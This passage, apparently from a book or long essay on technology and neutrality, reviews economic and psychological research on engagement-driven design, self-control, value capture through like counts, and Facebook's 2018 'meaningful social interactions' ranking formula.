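*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) disputes this assumption with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host can't tell these cases apart by how much the guest has eaten.

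To make this precise, they model a user who sees a series of posts or videos and has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. The model has four parameters:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as she is still interested.
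- W is the value of what she could have done instead in the time that an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that she carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. It starts with a stretch that the reflective self wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains her v − W per item. After that, she carries on for as long as the impulsive self keeps responding, which is p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets no value from these items and loses W on each, because she could have been doing something else. Adding the two parts gives:

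session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective self then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in items | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
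| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement doubles between the first row and the fourth, while the user's welfare falls to zero. At a moreishness of 0.9, a visit would last 14 items on average and leave her 4 worse off, so her reflective self stops opening the app. To the company, it would look as if one of its keenest users had suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only the moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

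Suppose the company improves its content instead, so that p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875. The average session is again eight items, as in the third row, but the user's welfare is 8 instead of 2. A company that measures only session length can't tell which change it has made.

Moreish content may also be better. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, then raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session and raises the user's welfare from 5 to 6. Raising p further to 0.75 lengthens the session to eight items, but her welfare falls back to 5. Engagement is then a good guide to what users want until p reaches a certain point, after which it becomes a bad one.

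The company in this model has no advertisers and wants only to make its users happy. It harms them because it treats their behaviour as a record of their wishes. So even if everyone at a real company meant well, we could not infer that its feed was good for users.

The model is consistent with part of the revealed-preference reply. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts what will follow, so people open it only if they expect to gain overall. Their behaviour shows that they prefer this app to no app, but not that they prefer it to a less moreish version. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. A defender of the companies could question this, because someone who plans to spend the evening on her tax return and looks at her sister's holiday photos instead has not obviously made a mistake. The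 model also cannot show how moreish real apps are.

### Limits that people set for themselves

One way to find out is to let people restrict their own future use and see whether they do. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 42% did not want to change the time they spent on their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

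The researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Using it was optional and unpaid, but 89% of them set limits. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool averaged 22 minutes (16%) less use a day than people without it. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

Anyone who trusts behaviour over words has to count setting a limit, and paying for it, as behaviour too. The same people chose one day to stop themselves scrolling and chose to scroll the next evening. Their behaviour reveals both preferences, so it can't settle which one a company ought to serve.

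Another part of the experiment tested whether social media use is habit-forming. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, which fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still using social media for 12 minutes a day less than the others, so cutting down for a while had evidently made it easier to use less later.

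From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

If this estimate is roughly right, the revealed-preference reply holds for about two-thirds of the time people spend on social media. The economists put the cost of the excess at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. So people can use a product more than they want to and still be much better off with it than without it. Cutting down brought only modest gains in well-being, mainly in concentration, and had no significant effect on happiness,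 anxiety or depression. But people cut down for only a few weeks.

The participants also underestimated how much they would use their phones. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's original article, *Digital Addiction* (2022), likewise describes people as partly unaware of their self-control problems. This weakens the one revealed-preference claim that the Kleinberg model still allowed, because someone who expects to look at five posts but looks at ten may open an app she would have avoided if she had predicted correctly.

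The estimate has several weaknesses. The participants were volunteers who had answered Facebook advertisements, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective. On the other hand, the experiment came before short videos took over many feeds, and it excluded anyone under 18.

The 31% also doesn't measure the effect of design, which is a larger gap for the question of neutrality. People in the same survey said they had trouble with exercise, saving and unhealthy food, so some of them might overuse even the plainest app. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to spend more time on the app in future. Both kinds can lengthen sessions, so telling them apart requires studies of particular features.

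### Switching features off

One app can have features of both kinds. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*. Autoplay and recommendations mostly made them feel less in control, whereas search and playlists made them feel more in control. In follow-up sessions, users wanted more control when they had come to the app for something specific.

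The clearest evidence that a single feature prolongs use comes from an experiment on Netflix viewers. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly split 76 regular US viewers into two equal groups, one of which turned autoplay off. After 10 to 17 days, the viewers requested their records from Netflix, which also covered the six months before the experiment. Those without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They waited about 24 seconds longer between episodes, but came back for another session as soon as before.

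Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much in character. Both had the same programmes and the same button for the next episode, and the settings differed only in whether a viewer had to press it. The experiment therefore answers the question that Klenk and Morrow's work raised, whether behaviour changes when the design changes and the people stay the same. The exact figures are less certain, because the groups were small and the participants knew which setting they had. Participants also shared their accounts with an average of about two other people, and that viewing may have affected the records.

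It is harder to say whether autoplay is addictive in Allcott and colleagues' sense. Participants had generally felt in control of their viewing beforehand. Afterwards, without knowing the results, they disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effects. Autoplay may be a nuisance to some viewers but useful to others, such as someone feeding a baby.

By contrast, *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 205 participants, found that people who turned off their notifications for a week checked their phones as often as before and spent as long on them. Their checking felt less like a habit, but they became more afraid of missing out.

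Fitz and colleagues also tested what happens when notifications still arrive, but at predictable times. For two weeks, their 237 participants received notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, written by one of the researchers, reports that people who got three batches a day felt happier, more productive and less stressed than people who got notifications as usual, and unlocked their phones less often. People who got none were more anxious and unlocked their phones as often as ever.

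The researcher compares the people without notifications to Skinner's pigeons, which kept pecking after the food stopped. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that people check their phones because they expect messages, which still arrive when the phone is silenced. The hourly batches are also a problem for the slot machine comparison. They were perfectly predictable, so if unpredictability were the main cause of the trouble, they should have helped too, but they had few benefits. The number of interruptions may matter more. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which each notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds, and the number of notifications predicted distraction better than total screen time did.

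Removing recommendations can even increase the time people spend in an app. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested several versions of an app for watching YouTube videos, each for a week. The researchers expected people to spend the least time in the version without recommendations, but people spent the most time in it. With recommendations, they browsed more and started more videos but watched each one for less time. Without them, people may have chosen more carefully and enjoyed their choices more. If so, the extra time was a good sign, and a regulator who judged the two designs by time spent would have picked the wrong one.

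Tools that add an obstacle, such as a short pause before an app opens, have had some success. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, people who had such a tool reported less problematic phone use than a control group, but their confidence that they could regulate their own use rose no more than the control group's. The improvement may therefore depend on keeping the tool.

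So the interface affects how people use their phones, but a feature's resemblance to a slot machine is a poor predictor of how large its effect will be. Autoplay had a clear effect, although there is nothing unpredictable about moving on to the next episode of a series. Turning off notifications, which arrive unpredictably, did not change people's use.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A user with perfect self-control might still be on a platform that she wishes did not exist. Suppose that, compared with nobody having an app, a student is 2 points worse off if she and all her friends use it, because it takes up her evenings, and 5 points worse off if she is the only one without it. She will use the app, and so will her friends if they are in the same position. Each chooses it freely and rationally, but they would all be better off if nobody had it. Their choices show only that using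 the app is better than being left out.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this pattern among American college students in summer 2023. Their main analysis covered 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first asked how much money each student would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They also asked the students to imagine that the researchers had recruited two-thirds of their university, and that all the participants, including themselves, would deactivate together. Students could demand money to accept this or offer money to make it happen.

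| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

An economist who saw only the first row would conclude that both apps make their users considerably better off. The other rows suggest that many students wanted the money mainly as compensation for being left out. Asked why they still used the platforms, students most often cited fear of missing out. Other participants in the same study placed a high value on map apps even when everyone would lose them together, so the students' answers did not simply reflect a dislike of technology.

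The results are stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where slightly more than half of the users would not have paid. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the apps more. No mass deactivation took place, because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, though students in the Instagram study had put the chance of it at 45% on average. Wanting a month off an app also does not imply wanting it abolished. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram.

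Like the skippers in Morrow's fishing example, these students can end up worse off without any vice or weakness of will. The trap comes from the number of people on the platform, so it can arise without autoplay or infinite scroll. But companies can use design to strengthen it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from other iPhones in blue and messages from Android phones in green. The colours may help to sell iPhones by marking out people who don't have one, without making the phones any better. Snapchat's streaks could have a similar effect, since someone who leaves the app also ends her friends' streaks with her.

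### Addiction or habit

Critics often call social media addictive, and thousands of plaintiffs now accuse the companies in court of addictive design. In economics, a product is addictive if using it now increases later use and people have trouble keeping to their own plans to use less. Allcott and colleagues found both, and conclude that many people are addicted. Psychiatrists use a different standard, which includes continuing a behaviour despite its harmful consequences. The DSM-5, their main American diagnostic manual, lists gambling disorder as a diagnosis but not social media addiction.

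Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media vary widely because researchers have no agreed definition. *Social media addiction*, an article on attachment and mental distress, cites a meta-analysis in which estimates ranged from 0 to 82%. The average was 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on how strict the criteria were.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think that most heavy use is habit and that people overestimate their own addiction. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises their research. In a roughly representative sample of 380 American Instagram users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that journalists have encouraged people to think they are addicted. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles with the phrase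 "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit".

Allcott and colleagues' own survey appears to contradict this, since 41% of their participants often or always had at least one of the more severe signs of addiction. But one sign is much less than the cluster of symptoms that Anderson and Wood looked for, and the survey asked about smartphones in general rather than Instagram. Both findings can be right. A person who reaches for her phone in every queue, and would rather not, has a habit and a mild self-control problem, but she may have no cravings, withdrawal or trouble at work.

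The disagreement also matters less for neutrality than it may seem to, because a design can build a habit as well as an addiction. If Anderson and Wood are right, the slot machine comparison exaggerates what happens to most users, few of whom resemble the heavy gamblers Schüll interviewed. But Harris himself spoke of habits, and the Netflix experiment found that autoplay affected ordinary viewers without diagnosing any of them with an addiction.

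Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, thinks addiction may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for the vast majority. In a newsletter quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), she adds that applying the word to everyone would weaken the case against the platforms, because it would shift attention from the product's design to the individual's diagnosis. Anderson and Wood's results only partly support this worry. When they prompted 824 other Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction, the users felt less in control and blamed themselves more, but they also blamed the platform more.

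## Likes and follower counts: how a score changes what people aim at

The experiments on autoplay, notifications and self-set limits mostly measured how long or how often people used their phones. Someone who scrolls until one in the morning and wishes she had stopped at eleven still knows what she wanted. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that social media can also change what people want. His example is Twitter (now X), which shows users a running score for what they say.

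Even if a platform only measures what people already value, its scores could change what they aim at. A defender of neutrality can argue that people like and share posts because they think they are good, and that the app only shows how many people did so. But a bathroom scale only measures weight, and the Consilience Project complained that people came to prize the measurement above their health. Nguyen explains how the same thing could happen to conversation.

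### A goal and a score

Nguyen starts with games, whose designers decide what players will try to do as well as what they are able to do. People playing charades try hard to convey a film title without speaking, though they had no wish to do so before the game and stop caring when it ends. Nguyen calls this striving play, because the players take on a goal for the sake of the struggle, whereas achievement players want the win itself. Nguyen and his spouse are striving players. Both try as hard as they can to win, but if they were enjoying a game at which they were evenly matched and one of them found a strategy guide, neither would want to read it.

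Goals in a game are also unusually clear. A player can see how many points each move is worth, but a parent choosing between a day's work and taking the children to the aquarium has no common unit for comparing the two. Nguyen thinks games are a relief from ordinary life largely because of this clarity.

Gamification adds points and rankings to activities that are not games. Its best-known advocate, the game designer Jane McGonigal, hopes it will make dull tasks enjoyable. Nguyen objects that gamification increases motivation by giving people a simpler goal, which changes the activity. When Disney ranked its hospitality workers by speed, productivity rose, but so did injuries. The workers called the system the "electronic whip" and said it motivated them even though they hated it.

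People talk to each other for many reasons, such as to warn neighbours about a closed road, console a friend or change somebody's mind about a tax. Unlike a dinner party conversation, Twitter gives every post a count of likes and every account a count of followers, which anyone can compare with their own. People who start to aim at raising these numbers replace their various aims with the same single one.

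Nguyen calls Twitter's counters "design for gamification", and says that gamification itself happens only when a user adopts the score as a goal. He doesn't think that Twitter forces anyone to do this.

### What a like leaves out

Nguyen gives several reasons why a writer who aims for likes will write differently from one who aims to inform readers or be kind to them. These reasons apply even if the score is a fair summary of everyone's values, as the defender might say. One reader likes a post because it is informative and another because it is kind, so a post with many likes has probably served many purposes.

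People usually press the like button straight away or not at all. If a post annoys a reader and she realises three weeks later that it was right, she is unlikely to go back and like it. The count therefore favours posts that people already agree with.

The count also gives every like the same weight, however much the post meant to the reader. Nguyen compares it with Rotten Tomatoes, a website that scores films by the percentage of favourable reviews. A film that every critic finds slightly better than average scores 100%, while one that half the critics find brilliant and half find baffling scores 50%. When teaching, Nguyen sometimes says things he expects to reach only one or two students, and he thinks that worthwhile. On Twitter, such a remark would look like a failure because it would get few likes.

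Writers who all pursued likes would become more similar, even if likes recorded people's judgements perfectly. Nguyen compares a world of artists who each follow their own taste with one in which each tries to please as many other artists as possible.

He also compares posts with shoes. Shoes used to be for walking, but the function of many shoes now is to get bought, so they look better in the shop than they really are. This is close to the idea of a selected function. If people repeat the kinds of post that get likes and drop the kinds that don't, getting likes helps explain why the surviving kinds exist, even if their writers believe they are just saying what they think.

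### Value capture

A score can affect someone for an evening or for years. Nguyen's term for the lasting effect is value capture, which he defines most carefully in *Value Capture* (2024). It has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of a value, which is typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
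3. They adopt this version without modifying it, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Nguyen opens with a European holiday that a relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily totals. Like Gabe Zichermann, Nguyen accepts that a Fitbit gets people to exercise more. He objects that nothing on the holiday measured art or friendship.

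People can pay attention to a number without value capture. Someone can aim at a daily step count for a few months, then check whether she feels any better and give it up if she doesn't. A campaigner on Twitter who wants followers to help her cause won't post something popular that would damage it. Both treat the number as a means, whereas a captured user has no further purpose that would give her a reason to hold back.

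Other users may treat Twitter as a game, saying whatever gets the most likes and forgetting about it afterwards. Their lasting values don't change, but Nguyen thinks they do harm in a different way. Unlike people playing charades, who all know that it is a game, most people reading a political post assume that the writer means it.

The best-documented case of value capture that Nguyen discusses is the ranking of American law schools by *US News & World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that applicants used to choose between schools with different missions, often after thinking about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants relied largely on them. Nguyen accepts that some may have kept their old values and followed the rankings only because they knew employers read them too, but he reports that a majority seemed to care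 about the rankings directly. He also cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which governments became eager to climb although it carried no concrete rewards. The lack of rewards makes incentives a less likely explanation, though a government may have wanted prestige all along.

### What *The Score* adds

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) is more personal and more favourable to scores. In an excerpt, *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, he describes taking up rock climbing, where every route has a difficulty grade. At one stage he became so desperate to reach the next grade that he climbed badly, until a friend told him to savour the movement. But he also writes that without the grades he would never have discovered the pleasure of moving well, because harder climbs forced him to pay attention to his body.

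He was less lucky with philosophy. Two websites rank the profession's departments and journals. Neither has any official authority, but he still gave up the large questions that had drawn him to the subject to write the narrow articles that did well.

The book also covers more than apps. Nguyen told Prospect, in *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), that he had meant to explain the effects of algorithms and gamification over the past 20 years, but came to see them as the latest step in a 400-year expansion of record-keeping by large institutions. They need measures that thousands of people can apply in the same way, and there is usually what he calls a "gap" between what they can easily track and what matters. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, games and institutions differ in who is in charge. A player who dislikes a game's scoring can play something else, but a student can't easily opt out of grades.

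Climbing grades changed what Nguyen was trying to do, even though nobody introduced them to keep climbers hooked, which makes social media companies look less unusual. A company therefore can't defend its like and follower counts merely by showing that it meant no harm, and critics can't infer harmful intent from value capture.

### Do likes change what people post?

Nguyen's account of Twitter rests mainly on argument and anecdote, but researchers have tested part of it by asking whether likes affect people's behaviour as food affects an animal's. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) studied when people post, using a theory of how fast a rat presses a lever. Posting again quickly takes effort, but someone who waits misses likes she could have been collecting. The more likes she usually gets, the more she misses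 with each hour of waiting.

In a simple version of this idea, the cost of leaving a gap of t hours between posts is

cost = C/t + R × t

where C is how much effort posting takes and R is the average number of likes per hour. The cost is lowest when t is the square root of C/R. The table uses invented numbers, with C = 16.

| Gap between posts | Cost at 1 like an hour | Cost at 4 likes an hour |
|---|---|---|
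| 1 hour | 17 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 10 | **16** |
| 4 hours | **8** | 20 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 34 |

The best gap between posts is four hours when likes are scarce and two hours when they are plentiful. Someone who learns from likes should therefore post more often when she has been getting more of them.

Lindström and colleagues checked this against more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's recent rate of likes was high for them. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter.

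These figures could arise without any learning. For example, a holiday can lead someone both to post more often and to take better photographs, which get more likes. To rule out such explanations, the researchers had 176 people post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session, and made each post appear to get 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, though the experiment was short and memes are not much like family photographs.

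In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues come closer to Nguyen's claim than research on how often people post, because they studied what people wrote. They trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

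When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The analysis allowed for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The result also held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days, which matters because a scandal can make people angry for several days and also bring their outraged tweets more likes and shares.

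The effect is small, and it was even smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer. They may have done most of their learning early on, in which case a day-to-day comparison understates how much they have learned from likes. Or the people who stay on Twitter for years may be those who care less about likes.

Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter. They conclude from all their studies that approval makes further outrage more likely. Besides responding to likes, users followed the habits of the people around them, and in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, they responded less to feedback on their own tweets.

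Brady and colleagues write that such results would contradict the idea that platforms are neutral channels that do not alter what people express. The results do contradict that idea, but they are consistent with the neutrality thesis, which allows artefacts to have effects.

### Learning what works or changing one's aims

A person can learn that outrage gets likes without coming to care about likes. A campaigner against the closure of a hospital may notice that her angry posts reach 10,000 people and her careful ones reach 200, and write angry posts more often to save the hospital. Her behaviour would fit Brady and colleagues' results, but her aim would be the same as before.

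Someone who posts more outraged tweets may not be angrier. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they tweeted, and found that readers judged them more outraged than they said they were. So a rise in outraged language doesn't show an equal rise in outrage, let alone a change in values.

The experiments thus answer the objection that the correlations reflect only who gets likes and when, at least for the timing of posts and probably for outrage. They only partly answer the objection that users can ignore the numbers. For about 30% of the Instagram users, a model in which likes made no difference explained the timing of posts better than the learning model did. Lindström and colleagues also found a group of users across the four sites who seemed especially insensitive to likes. Many people evidently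 do ignore likes, or at least don't time their posts by them, but that doesn't show that the others could easily do the same.

Neither study addresses the objection that scores can help people pursue aims they endorse. People buy Fitbits and use the language app Duolingo because they expect the points to keep them going when their willpower fails. Nguyen acknowledges that value capture can be voluntary and is not always wrong. He thinks the usual problem is that the measure fits the person poorly. People normally adjust their values as they find out what interests or bores them, as he did when he stopped chasing climbing grades. Someone who has adopted a platform's measure can't adjust it, because she has no say in how the platform counts likes. This argument is more persuasive about conversation than about learning vocabulary, where the number of words a person knows is close to what she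 wants.

Instagram began hiding like counts from some users in 2019, and in 2021 it let everyone choose whether to hide them. People could still look up the totals for their own posts, so the change removed the public comparison but left each user with a private score. To test Nguyen's claim, a trial would have to hide those totals too from a random half of users, after asking everyone what they hoped to achieve by posting. It would then have to compare what the two groups wrote as well as how long they spent in the app. If users who could see their totals moved further from their original hopes, even when that meant giving up something they had said they cared about, that would be evidence of value capture and not just of skill.

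### Aims that come from the design

The slot machine also has a running score, the player's credits, but Schüll's gamblers did not seem to be captured by it. The woman who would rather gamble away a jackpot than stop to collect it wanted credits so that she could go on playing, not for their own sake. This resembles what Nguyen calls striving play, except that she lost her savings as well as her time. By contrast, if Nguyen is right about follower counts, some people who join a platform to talk to their friends end up wanting followers, and still want them after they put the phone down.

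This is a problem for the comparison with hammers and knives. Defenders of neutrality say that a hammer serves whatever purpose its user brings to it, which assumes that she has a purpose before she picks it up, but a captured user got hers from the counter. Nguyen writes that in such cases "a standard for evaluation is embedded in a technology", and contrasts this with a notebook, which helps people remember things without grading them. Pitt could answer that a counter displays a number and people decide to treat it as a standard. He has a point, since some users don't. But Twitter's designers decided what to count and to show it beside every post, and a number that anyone can compare with their own is easier to treat as a standard than a note in a diary.

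Value capture would also be hard to detect with the methods economists have used to study self-control. Allcott and colleagues could identify people who used their phones more than they wanted to by the limits those people set on themselves. Someone who now wants followers above all has no reason to set a limit, and may say in a survey that she is satisfied with the app. The revealed-preference reply would then seem to fit her, since she does what she says she wants. To show that something has gone wrong, a critic would have to know what she wanted before she joined, or find signs that the new aim suits her badly, such as the loss of pleasure Nguyen noticed in his own work.

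## Facebook's 2018 feed formula and values that nobody intended

Twitter shows users how many likes each post has, but platforms also use likes and comments out of sight to decide which posts people see first. In January 2018 Facebook changed how its feed ranked posts, saying it wanted to bring friends and relatives closer together. By the end of the year, its own researchers were warning that the new formula gave publishers a reason to post divisive material. By the following spring, political parties in several countries had made similar complaints.

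There is no sign that anybody at Facebook wanted this. A defender of neutrality can therefore reply that the anger was an accident, and that an unintended harm can't be a value of the design. This reply implies that an intended effect could be one, so the formula might embody friendship, which its makers did intend to promote. Pitt would not accept even that. But someone who accepts what van de Poel and Kroes say about sea dikes could still use the reply to deny that Facebook's formula embodied anything bad.

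### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them "have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

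In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, wrote that the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and place those higher. He said publishers and businesses would reach fewer people. He added that "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting, did not count as meaningful interaction and that Facebook would continue to demote it.

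Facebook also had a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, one employee mentioned both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them. The two reasons are compatible, since Zuckerberg may have sincerely believed that more conversation would be good for both users and the business.

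### How the formula counted

In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes for CNN how Facebook built its new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month at the end of 2017. The company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful. It also looked at experiments that gave some posts extra likes and others extra comments, to predict how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

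In the first half of 2018, Facebook's formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare with no added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment of about five words was long enough to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

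These points did not depend on what a comment said. "You have my deepest sympathy" and "You people are a disgrace" are both five words long, so each would earn 30 points. Many users in the surveys had also put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned as many points as a long comment.

Suppose the software predicts these responses from every 100 people who see each of two invented posts. The last column uses the weights Facebook adopted in September 2020, which were 0 for an angry reaction and 2 for a love reaction. It assumes a long comment still had a weight of 30.

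| Post | Likes | Reactions | Long comments | Score if everything counts as 1 | Score in early 2018 | Score from September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's baby photo | 20 | 6 love | 1 | 27 | 80 | 62 |
| A party's attack on its rival | 5 | 12 angry | 1 | 18 | 95 | 35 |

The photo ranks first if every response counts equally, but the attack overtakes it under the 2018 weights. Under the 2020 weights, the photo ranks first again. However, lowering the weight for anger has a limited effect while comments count for so much. If the attack drew two long comments instead of one, it would score 65 in the last column and rank above the photo again.

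The discount for strangers should have helped the photo, because the attack's 2018 score would fall from 95 to 28.5 if everyone who responded to it was a stranger to the party. But the discount presumably wouldn't apply if a user's uncle reshared the attack and his relatives argued about it in the comments, because they know each other. In a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook acknowledged that the change had made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

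The real calculation was far more complicated than this example. Facebook has said its predictions could draw on more than 10,000 signals, according to Merrill and Oremus's Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021).

### Publishers and parties adapt

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

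That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The pattern also appeared when the researcher looked at 13 other popular publishers and websites. The resulting memo warned that some publishers would take advantage of this at the expense of their readers.

In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that political parties had complained to the company about the new formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the formula had raised negative posts from half of its output to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". Parties also said that engagement with their positive and policy posts had fallen dramatically, and some said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.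 The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

Brady and colleagues found a similar pattern on Twitter, where people expressed slightly more outrage after earlier outrage had brought them likes and shares. A party may well respond more strongly than an ordinary user, since it has staff whose job is to notice what works.

### Evidence from leaked documents

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed the internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which a group of 17 news organisations then obtained. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released 37 of the files for Gizmodo in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* and called the view the files offer "unfiltered, if fragmented".

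Employees wrote these notes for each other, so they are good evidence of what staff knew and when, but weaker evidence of how the formula affected politics. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has become nastier has a motive to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed also had a motive to complain, because its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Traffic to Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, fell by 46%, so divisive material evidently did not guarantee success.

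The timing of the change also makes its effects hard to isolate. In Spain, a risk consultancy found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. But the count began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier under any formula.

Research from outside the company is mixed. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) examined posts from the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. The proportion of political posts rose sharply after the 2018 change, mainly because there were fewer non-political ones. That fits Peretti's complaint about animals and self-care, although the study covers what these pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed users. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*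 (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. The paper concludes only that the new formula may have caused this.

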